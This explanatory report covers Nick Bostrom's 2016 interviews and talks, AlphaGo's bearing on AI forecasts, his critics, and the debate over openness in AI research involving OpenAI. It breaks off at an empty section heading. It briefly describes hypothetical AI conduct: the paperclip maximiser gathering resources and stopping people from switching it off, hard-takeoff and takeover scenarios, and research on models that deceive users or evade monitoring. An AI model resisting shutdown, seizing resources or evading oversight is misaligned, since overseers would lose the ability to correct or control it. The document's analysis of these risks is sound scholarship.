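# Nick Bostrom's interviews and public talks in 2016

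## Bostrom's public role in 2016 and the record of his appearances

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who studies how technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), could change humanity's long-term prospects. In 2016 he was a professor at the University of Oxford and ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre he had founded there in 2005. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) had made him one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and during 2016 he talked about them on the radio, in the press and at conferences. Journalists had new reasons to ask him about AI. OpenAI, a laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges and a stated wish to share its research, had launched in December 2015. In March 2016 the paperback of *Superintelligence* came out, and AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the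 Go champion Lee Sedol.

*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) traces the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of that money paid for a few researchers for three years. The institute's researchers at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, then moved towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing again. By the end of 2016 the institute had around 24 people, including associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Much of their work concerned existential risk, Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future prospects. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about catastrophic risks, and that chapter grew to become the whole project.

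### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" only for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nothing at the time came close to that. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview for Oxford University Press' blog, he described the AI of the day as mostly specialised programs, such as those that play chess, rank search results or transcribe speech, many of them better than people at their one task.

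The argument starts from human-level machine intelligence, AI that can do most human intellectual work about as well as people can. Bostrom thinks such machines are possible, and in the book he relies on other people's estimates of when they might arrive. Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, highlights the estimates of the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who put the chance at 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. The argument does not depend on how the machines are built. Engineers might build them by synthetic means or copy individual human brains in software, a method known as whole brain emulation. Bostrom told Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that he considers emulation the less likely route.

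Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine at the human level could do some of it. A better design would yield a machine that is better at designing, which could improve the design again. The rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design is called the intelligence explosion. Its speed matters a great deal because it affects how many parties end up with the technology. If the climb from human level to far beyond it takes days or months, the leading project may finish before its rivals have begun, and Bostrom thinks that it could turn such a lead into lasting dominance. The result might be a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A climb that takes decades would favour a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI.

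Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost any aim, including one that people would find worthless. His best-known illustration is a machine told to raise a paperclip factory's output. To do this, it keeps improving itself until it has turned first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities. This requires no malice or malfunction. Nearly any final goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both help it achieve that goal.

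Bostrom made the same point to Fitch when discussing the word "empathy", which he thinks conflates understanding what others feel with caring about it. Psychopaths often do the first but not the second. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to be very good at understanding what people think and feel, but he sees no reason for it to care unless its designers succeed in making it care.

Oxford University Press summed this up with a comparison on its page for the paperback, Bostrom (2016), *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people could come to depend on machines in the same way. Unlike the gorillas, people get to build the machines. This raises the control problem, which is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend.

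A solution would still leave the political problem of ensuring that the people whom advanced AI empowers use it for the common good, since a system that reliably obeys its owner would also carry out harmful orders. Competition makes both problems worse if it turns into a race in which developers accept more risk to finish first. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that the journal *AI & Society* printed in 2016. In the model, competing teams skimp on safety precautions to get ahead. The paper shows which factors raise or lower the danger at equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

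Nobody in 2016 could test the later steps directly, since no machine had reached the human level, so readers had to judge them on plausibility. Their judgments differed widely.

### Why a 2014 book was still news

*Superintelligence* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, which few books by academic philosophers do. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommended it too. Thornhill was still citing both men in the *Financial Times* in July 2016. In *Nick Bostrom On The Single Most Important Challenge*, an interview for *Forbes*, High (2016) named Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking as people Bostrom had influenced. The organisers of IP Expo, a technology conference, put the same three names in their speaker listing.

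None of the three was an AI researcher, so their praise is poor evidence that the book's argument is right, though it is good evidence of the book's reach. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and professor of computer science at Berkeley, found Bostrom's case for the importance of the subject persuasive. Other specialists flatly rejected it, which gave journalists a dispute between well-known people to cover. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile from November 2015, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence attributed the fear of machine intelligence to a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher was no more worried about it than about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the whole dispute was really about religion.

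The paperback gave editors a new reason to cover Bostrom. Oxford University Press dated the Australian release 29 March 2016, about two weeks after the AlphaGo match. President Obama discussed Bostrom's work in a conversation that Wired published in October 2016 as *Obama and Joi Ito on AI*.

FHI used Google News to count its media mentions and found around 2,500 for the year. This figure doesn't indicate how often Bostrom gave interviews, because it covers the whole institute and other staff also made news. More than a hundred articles, for instance, mentioned a paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning system safely.

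### What OpenAI announced in December 2015

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever introduced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a return (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then led the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Sutskever, a former Google researcher, directed the research, and Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. The funders included the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel as well as Amazon Web Services and Infosys. OpenAI said they had "committed" $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years, whereas Fortune (2015) reported the money as "donated".

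The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, but they did not make publication a rule. They also said they would share any patents with the world. This is close to what Bostrom meant by openness in a paper he finished in April 2016, which was the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas.

One sentence of OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The text now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". If Conn copied the text faithfully, the founders had a safety limit on sharing in mind from the first day, and the more cautious wording is the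 better starting point for comparing OpenAI's position with Bostrom's doubts about openness. The founders also wrote that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", which could cover both the control problem and the political one.

Bostrom and OpenAI had other ties. Altman had called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on its topic, and Musk had helped to pay for Bostrom's work. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge venture that Bostrom directed. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the grant programme. When reporters asked Bostrom about OpenAI in 2016, they were therefore asking about a laboratory co-chaired by one of his backers.

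Three days after the launch, Lashinsky (2015) wrote about it in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, alongside Bostrom's warning at the TED conference that March and Etzioni's rebuttal.

### Appearances with a confirmed date

Dated sources confirm appearances on four days of 2016. The earliest was a morning radio interview in New Zealand, RNZ's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence and where it might end up* (2016). High's *Forbes* interview and Thornhill's article followed within six weeks. The last was at IP Expo in London. A Business Insider reporter met Bostrom over breakfast before his talk there and covered the press conference after it (*Nick Bostrom*, 2016). *Newsweek* also reported on his appearance at the event.

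| Date in 2016 | Outlet or event | Occasion | Main subject | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | RNZ, *Nine To Noon* | Radio interview | The book and the dangers of AI | Listing and audio |
| 27 June | *Forbes*, High | Ninth interview in a series on AI | Bostrom's background, the risks of AI and possible remedies | Opening questions in print, longer audio |
| 14 July | *Financial Times*, Thornhill | Visit to FHI in Oxford | Whether people can control advanced AI | Full article |
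| 5 October | Business Insider | Breakfast interview before IP Expo | Which groups lead in general AI | News article |
| 5 October | IP Expo, London | Talk and press conference | AI and the contest to develop it | Speaker listing and press reports, including *Newsweek*'s |

The dates for *Forbes* and the *Financial Times* are publication dates, and the conversations took place earlier. Brockman, Etzioni and the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton all gave interviews for High's series before Bostrom did.

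Three other interviews might appear to date from 2016. The BBC's *Nick Bostrom* (2015), an edition of *HARDtalk*, aired on 14 September 2015, before OpenAI was founded. Philosophy 24/7's *Super Intelligence*, a podcast conversation with David Edmonds, is undated. Its introduction describes remarks by Obama as recent, so the introduction dates from October 2016 or later, but the conversation's recording date is unknown. Fitch's interview is also undated. He mentions Robin Hanson's "new book", evidently *The Age of Em*, which came out in 2016, so the interview may well date from that year or the next. It is a good source for Bostrom's ideas, but its uncertain date makes it a poor guide to what reporters were asking in any given month.

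FHI's review of the year mentions dozens of events, including the Seoul World Strategy Forum, C2 Montreal, the German technology fair CeBIT and IP Expo Europe, along with talks for the Bank of England and the US National Academies. But FHI credits these to its researchers as a group. A news report confirms that Bostrom was a speaker at IP Expo, but the review doesn't specify whether he or a colleague went to the others.

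The table is a sample, probably a small one. It leans towards English-language outlets, and its fullest items are articles in which journalists chose the quotations. Some entries survive only as audio or listings, which show that Bostrom spoke and roughly what about, but cannot support a close reading of his words. *The Guardian* also published an interview with him on 12 June 2016. The interview counts here only as an event, because its text was not consulted, and no claim about Bostrom's views relies on it.

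## What AlphaGo showed about the pace of AI, according to Bostrom and his critics

Of the events that sent reporters to Bostrom in 2016, only AlphaGo's victory tested a forecast in his book. The victory came years earlier than he had suggested it might. Some AI researchers concluded that the control problem had become more urgent, while others considered AlphaGo an excellent board-game program and no cause for alarm.

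### How AlphaGo worked and whom it beat

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all, as Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo* (2016), DeepMind's announcement of the program. AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions that engineers tune on examples.

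The policy network proposes promising moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time, beating the previous record of 44 per cent. Imitation might not be enough to beat the best players, so the program then played against itself and improved by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. DeepMind also used games of self-play to train the value network, which estimates the eventual winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo simulates many continuations of the game. It uses the policy network to limit the moves it tries and the value network to avoid searching every line to the end, then plays the move that did best in the simulations.

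AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against other leading Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 behind closed doors in London, a result DeepMind announced on 27 January 2016. In March the program beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee's 78th move decided the fourth game, the only one he won. In *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Taylor (2016) called the move a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition. AlphaGo's loss surprised some observers. In a commentary that the Future of Life Institute posted during the match, one observer wondered whether machines might spend longer than expected playing partly above the human level while still having flaws that a person can exploit.

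### The Go forecast and Bostrom's reading of the result

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) rated the best Go software of 2012 at 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. Programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year. If that continued, he wrote, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". A decade from 2012 ends around 2022, so the win over Lee came about six years early. Thornhill left out the condition that progress continue at the same rate and counted from the book's publication in 2014, which makes the miss look larger.

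Bostrom was not unusually cautious. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected AlphaGo's result to take at least another ten years, although Hassabis gave a looser estimate of "five or 10 years" at a news conference covered in the Science News article *Machine triumphs in strategy game*. By the five-year estimate, AlphaGo was only a few years early.

AlphaGo's win continued several years of earlier work. In his table, Bostrom had already credited the Go programs of 2012 to machine learning and Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations. AlphaGo combined the same kind of search with deep neural networks. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* likewise found no genuinely novel breakthrough in its algorithms. Yet Bostrom told Thornhill in July that progress had been "faster over the past two years than most people expected". Both can be true, because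 a laboratory with enough money and computing power can get results from known ideas sooner than expected.

He did not offer a new date because of this. He told Thornhill that researchers might break through a conceptual "false wall" and then advance quickly, or they might get bogged down, as they had before.

Others were more willing to draw conclusions. Bart Selman, a computer scientist, told the Future of Life Institute for *The human dethroning continues* that progress was "clearly accelerating", though one match is limited evidence for that. *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016), AFP's report of 12 March, quoted Stuart Russell as saying that faster progress made the long-term outcome a more urgent question. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fears. The report did not quote Bostrom, but it quoted his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, who compared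 symbolic victories to the peaks of waves and said that "it is the underlying flood we should be watching".

Bostrom returned to the match in January 2017, in his slides for *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He asked what would follow human-level AI, then quoted a series of Lee's public statements, from the expectation of winning "by a near landslide" to "I kind of felt powerless", before giving his answer, "Superintelligence". The sequence illustrates the claim in his book *Superintelligence* that machines would probably not pause at the human level.

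Go's longer history supports that claim only in part. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs had probably passed human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, so crossing the human range took about thirty years. Later progress was much faster. Only five months separated the matches against Fan and Lee, and by October 2017 a new version could win 89 of 100 games against the May version.

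### Littman on specialised machines

Michael Littman, a professor of computer science at Brown University, accepted that AlphaGo was a milestone and expected more like it. In his Scientific American essay *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, Littman (2016) argued that machines will probably beat people at any task with a precisely stated goal. He argued that a machine built for one purpose is more effective because it lacks the abilities people need for everything else, just as a hoe digs up roots better than a hand axe but is worse at cutting wood. Computers had already overtaken people at multiplication and chess, and Go looked like the next case. Littman thought people would stay valuable because they keep extending their intelligence and changing how they measure its success.

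If he is right, the match is good evidence about well-defined tasks but weak evidence about general ability. Bostrom had written much the same about chess. A special-purpose algorithm proved enough to play like a grandmaster, although people had once supposed that a program would need general intelligence to do so. Such a program, he wrote, "plays chess; it can do no other".

The disagreement is about the method. Silver and Hassabis thought AlphaGo's most significant feature was its use of general learning techniques instead of hand-crafted rules, and they hoped to extend those techniques to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Littman did not rule out such wider uses, and he mentioned self-driving cars as a possible use of the same technology in Brown University's *Michael Littman Comments On Google's AlphaGo Program In TechCrunch* (2016).

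The first key question is whether skill at a closed game carries over to open-ended tasks. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself endlessly and always learn whether it won. Few jobs allow that kind of practice. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?*, a commentary from April 2016, discussed AlphaGo alongside Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours users had taught Tay racist and sexist ideas, and Microsoft switched it off.

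### Cegłowski on the intelligence explosion

Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, attacked the book's whole argument in a talk at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He posted the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He did not discuss AlphaGo, but several of his points concern how fast AI could advance.

Cegłowski's most substantial objection was based on the AI that actually worked. He said it had succeeded by training relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. Trained networks are hard to interpret, and engineers cannot keep adjusting a particular part to make them smarter. They can only retrain them on more data. He argued that a rapid intelligence explosion requires such a part, which a machine could improve repeatedly to become better at improving itself. He compared this to a surgeon operating on the part of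 his own brain that is good at neurosurgery.

He also doubted that a new mind could develop quickly, because it would have to learn from the world and from people at the speed at which they move and talk, much as children do. He added that technical skill belongs more to a whole civilisation than to any single mind. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip.

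AlphaGo only partly fits Cegłowski's account. It started with a large stock of human games, as that account would predict, but then improved by playing against itself, without more human data. However, self-play only tuned networks that engineers had designed, and the program did not redesign itself.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He recommended an "outside view", in which a listener may distrust a movement that looks like a cult even if its reasoning seems irrefutable. That is a fair reason to be careful around enthusiasts, but it isn't evidence about machines, and it would also lead listeners to reject strange ideas that happen to be true. He also said that people "can't even build a secure webcam", and so can't hope to give a self-improving machine stable values. This supports Bostrom's concern, because if such a machine is possible, poor engineering makes it more dangerous.

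Cegłowski wanted people to focus instead on present harms, especially surveillance and the power it gives to those who run it. In August, Taylor similarly thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence. He was more concerned about economic disruption and the few corporations with enough data and computing power.

### What a missed Go forecast says about general intelligence

The other point in dispute is whether the error about Go is relevant to predicting human-level machine intelligence. Bostrom's Go forecast extended a measured trend, and progress outpaced that trend when a well-funded laboratory brought in stronger methods. General intelligence has no scale like the dan ranks, so nobody could say how many such jumps remained. The book also describes forecasts that were too early. Since the 1940s, forecasters have often placed human-level machines about twenty years away, and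 the expected date has receded by about a year every year.

Thornhill quoted an example from Russell that supports this modest reading. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it. The story is a reason to distrust confident claims that something is far off, but it doesn't support any particular early date.

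### The dates printed in the *Financial Times*

Thornhill wrote that Nilsson had based his dates for human-level machine intelligence on a survey of leading researchers, but Bostrom's book presents them as Nilsson's personal opinion. The dates come from Alexander Kruel's interview with Nilsson, *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. Kruel asked about roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. In the same interview, he put the chance of human extinction from badly designed AI during this century at 0.01 per cent.

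The survey in the book is a different one, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups of experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Source | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's own estimate, printed by Thornhill as a survey result | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
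| Müller and Bostrom, median of all four groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Because of the mix-up, one man's guess was taken for a poll result, and the experts looked more cautious than they were. The poll itself is not strong evidence, because only 31 per cent of those invited replied. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He also thought the experts put too little weight on late dates, because a 10 per cent chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. His case for early work on safety did not depend on such machines arriving soon.

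Etzioni ran his own poll in 2016, asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 replies listed in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never. Etzioni took this as a refutation of Bostrom. Allan Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had ignored what gave Bostrom's book its impact. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so someone could give that answer and still be worried.

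By December 2026 the poll's earliest date had passed, and no machine had met the poll's definition. The experts had given that date only a 10 per cent chance, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes their forecast. No machine had passed Nilsson's jobs test either, though general-purpose models could by then do a good deal of programming and office work. Forecasts made in 2026 still ranged from a few years to several decades.

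### The sceptics' claims ten years later

The methods developed for AlphaGo later proved useful for open-ended tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its latest Gemini models, which handle language, images, audio, video and code, reason with some of the techniques it pioneered with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. The company has an interest in telling its history this way, and it doesn't specify how much those techniques contribute. Taylor wrote in 2016 that nobody knew whether neural networks would ever use language as people do, but these networks now converse, translate and write well enough for everyday work. Littman's narrower claim still holds, because AlphaGo itself could only play Go.

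Cegłowski's argument from childhood has aged badly. Developers train models on recorded text and images in months, without raising them at human speed. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", interesting but inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". Researchers now run experiments on whether models deceive their users or evade monitoring. When Boing Boing recommended the talk in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), it quoted the line but left out "given our current technology", the part that has changed since the talk.

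His account of where progress comes from has held up better. Large amounts of data and retraining still matter, and trained networks are still hard to interpret. AI systems now help write the software for their successors, which is a step towards the feedback Bostrom described and Cegłowski thought implausible. But that process still involves people and enormous computing facilities, and it has not produced a leap from human level to superintelligence in days or months.

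## Whether AI research should be open: OpenAI's case and Bostrom's paper

OpenAI's founders planned to publish much of their research, partly to keep any one company or government from controlling advanced AI. Bostrom shared that concern but thought that giving everyone the same code could leave the leading developers no time to make their systems safe. In spring 2016 he described this trade-off in a paper that was, to his knowledge, the first academic paper directly on the subject.

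### The case for sharing

Musk and Altman explained their plan to the journalist Steven Levy in December 2015. They expected that having many AI systems, controlled by many people, would prevent one power from dominating. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) quotes the remark as one of OpenAI's stated motives.

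OpenAI called AI "an extension of individual human wills" in its launch announcement, and Musk took the idea further. Inverse reported that in September 2016 he told Altman he wanted to build benevolent AI into the brain of anyone who wished to have it.

The founders set a limit on sharing. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the announcement with the same safety wording as Conn's copy, so the original text almost certainly included that wording.

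Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the open-source AI project OpenCog, gave a fuller defence of openness in *Transparent AGI*, a post on the blog Multiverse According to Ben dated 20 March 2016. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel granted that any particular AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group, but he thought that openness also changes which AGI people build. He argued that commercial goals bias a company's researchers and lead them to overlook some risks, whereas a large and varied community would probably build something more robust and beneficial. Secrecy might therefore keep AGI away from malicious people but make accidents more likely among everyone else.

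Goertzel tied this to a guess about how AGI would work. If AGI depends on one simple trick, a trustworthy group has good reason to keep the trick secret. If it comes from combining many components over many years, departing employees will spread the secrets anyway, and outsiders can improve parts that no company cares about. He offered Linux as an inexact precedent and admitted that he had no conclusive argument. His main premise, that open development produces safer AGI, is little more than a suspicion. Linux shows that a scattered community can write reliable software, but its developers did not have to give a machine the right goals.

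### Alexander's Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander had criticized OpenAI's plan six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He thought the founders worried too much about who would use a superintelligence and too little about whether anyone could control it.

He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him and give him a lead. If he publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the program and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

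Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. But he feared a "hard takeoff", a very fast intelligence explosion in which an AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond people in a month. There would then be hardly any time when everyone had a useful AI of their own. His evidence was mainly biological. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, then only tens of thousands to get to people with nuclear weapons. That is a loose guide to engineering, since much of the later progress came from accumulated knowledge and not from better brains.

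Alexander also doubted that openness would prevent much harm, since governments can break up a monopoly. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too quickly for officials to react, which is when publishing the code would be most dangerous. This argument works well for a sudden seizure of power, but less well if a company gradually gains influence over the officials meant to restrain it.

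### Bostrom's three routes from openness to risk

In his paper, printed in the journal *Global Policy* in May 2017, Bostrom favoured nearly every kind of openness in the near term. One person's use of an algorithm takes nothing away from anyone else, so free release lets more people benefit. The gain would be small, because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their work.

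Over a longer period, openness could also reduce spending on research, because a firm earns less from an idea it cannot keep to itself. But the firm would still have a head start while others copied the idea, and it could attract talented researchers by letting them publish. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed AI up or slow it down. He thought that one laboratory's decision to share its basic research would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would do more good than harm in those years. Self-driving vehicles, for example, could eventually prevent most of the estimated 1.2 million road deaths a year.

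For the long term, Bostrom asked how openness would affect the control problem and the political problem. He considered three ways it could affect them: faster progress, a closer race and more involvement by outsiders.

Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already tend to share their work, so more openness would help them less than it would help the people making AI more capable. But superintelligence might reduce other existential risks, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and an earlier arrival would bring that protection sooner. An earlier arrival would also matter to people alive today, almost 1 per cent of whom die each year. Bostrom found the effect on the political problem hard to judge. He gave these effects of faster progress little weight because he expected openness to have only a modest influence on the speed of progress.

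Bostrom worried most about the closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them stay near the front. Suppose safety engineers need six months after the rest of the AI is ready to fit part of the control mechanism to the finished system. A developer two years ahead could wait and keep its lead, but one only a month ahead would lose it. Among many close rivals, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

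In another of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer using the safe version would lose a close race, but one with a long lead could use it for a while and spend that time looking for a faster safe design or getting other countries to agree to ban unsafe designs.

A closer race has mixed effects on the political problem. It makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, which was Musk's point. But it also makes a singleton less likely, meaning any arrangement, not necessarily a dictatorship, that solves the major problems of global coordination. Bostrom thought this could be catastrophic. Without a singleton, he feared, somebody would eventually release a cheap weapon that no country could afford to defend against, such as an engineered microbe. Owners of digital minds might also keep copying them until each one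 earned only its running costs, and no authority would be able to protect the minds' welfare.

More involvement by outsiders would mostly help. Developers get plenty of feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders could correct them. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making somebody else's product more capable. Governments that knew what was coming could plan for it or take over the leading projects. If developers firmly committed to sharing the benefits, their rivals would have less reason to race.

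Bostrom concluded that, in terms of existential risk, the closer race would probably make both problems worse. He added that someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably prefer it. To such a person, a small share of an enormous future is worth far more than nothing, and a larger share adds comparatively little. The dispute over openness is therefore partly about whose interests count, which forecasts can't settle.

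### The odds for small groups

Openness also affects who is likely to win. When everyone has the code, computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies, but a small group can also build on everyone else's discoveries. Bostrom illustrated the second effect in a footnote with a model he called "too simple to be realistic".

In the model, developers need *k* more ideas to build an advanced AI. A researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year, independently of the other ideas. After *y* years, a lone researcher has each idea with probability

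*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

A group of *n* researchers who pool their work has each idea with probability

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

Success requires all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher's chance is *p*^*k* and the group's is *q*^*k*. The group's advantage is the ratio (*q*/*p*)^*k*. The table shows the results for a rate of 0.01, a period of ten years and a group of ten.

| Missing ideas (*k*) | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
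|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 6.6 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 293 times |

If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the group is about 293 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other people publish two of the ideas, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed, which is less than its tenfold advantage in size.

The effect is just as large for many small competitors. If ten people work separately on the last missing idea, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63 per cent, the same as for the group. If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is below 1 per cent. Openness can therefore make many tiny teams serious contenders, and a careful laboratory would have to worry about the least careful of them.

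This holds only if ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power is scarce, Bostrom noted, openness favours those who are already rich and powerful. OpenAI's own experience suggests that computing power is scarce, and that a lone researcher with the last idea could not pay for enough of it. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million, but in early 2017 the founders realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year.

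### Separate answers for code, safety methods, capabilities and goals

A laboratory can publish some things and withhold others, so Bostrom gave each form of openness its own verdict.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good now, risky near the end | Late sharing makes the race closer |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Every developer can use them |
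| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

In *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) subdivided the category of technical information. She argued that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because others struggle to rebuild a working system from them. She thought that releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it, but that withholding all of it would lose outsiders' help and go against researchers' wish for recognition.

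Krakovna proposed a compromise, which was to publish the objective function, the part of the code that defines what the system should maximise, and withhold the optimisation code that makes it good at doing so. The public could then check the goal without getting the means to pursue it. This would reveal less about how today's AI models will behave, because their behaviour also depends on what they learn in training. Krakovna also pointed out that outsiders can hardly verify how much a company shares, and she suggested that the leading companies draw up joint guidelines.

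### Starting open and closing later

Bostrom's mixed conclusions about sharing code suggest that a laboratory could publish its work while advanced AI is far away, then stop. Early results would have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing them has little downside. But Bostrom wrote that a laboratory free to stop publishing at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits of AI, and such a promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

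Two of OpenAI's founders, Musk and Sutskever, had already agreed on this plan in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and asked for his counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court case *Musk v. Altman*. Sutskever summarised the danger much as Alexander had and wrote that, as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

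This was three months before Bostrom finished a paper that described openness as part of OpenAI's "brand identity". Readers of the launch announcement in 2016 could not have known about the plan, but the announcement did not rule it out, since it only encouraged researchers to publish.

Musk later sued OpenAI, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in his complaint, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's reply. By September 2026 the company was tying the release of its most capable models to safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, an ability that few people would want released as code. A laboratory that starts open may therefore have good safety reasons to close later. But Bostrom was right about the drawback, which is that OpenAI's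 early openness did not commit it to anything.

### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

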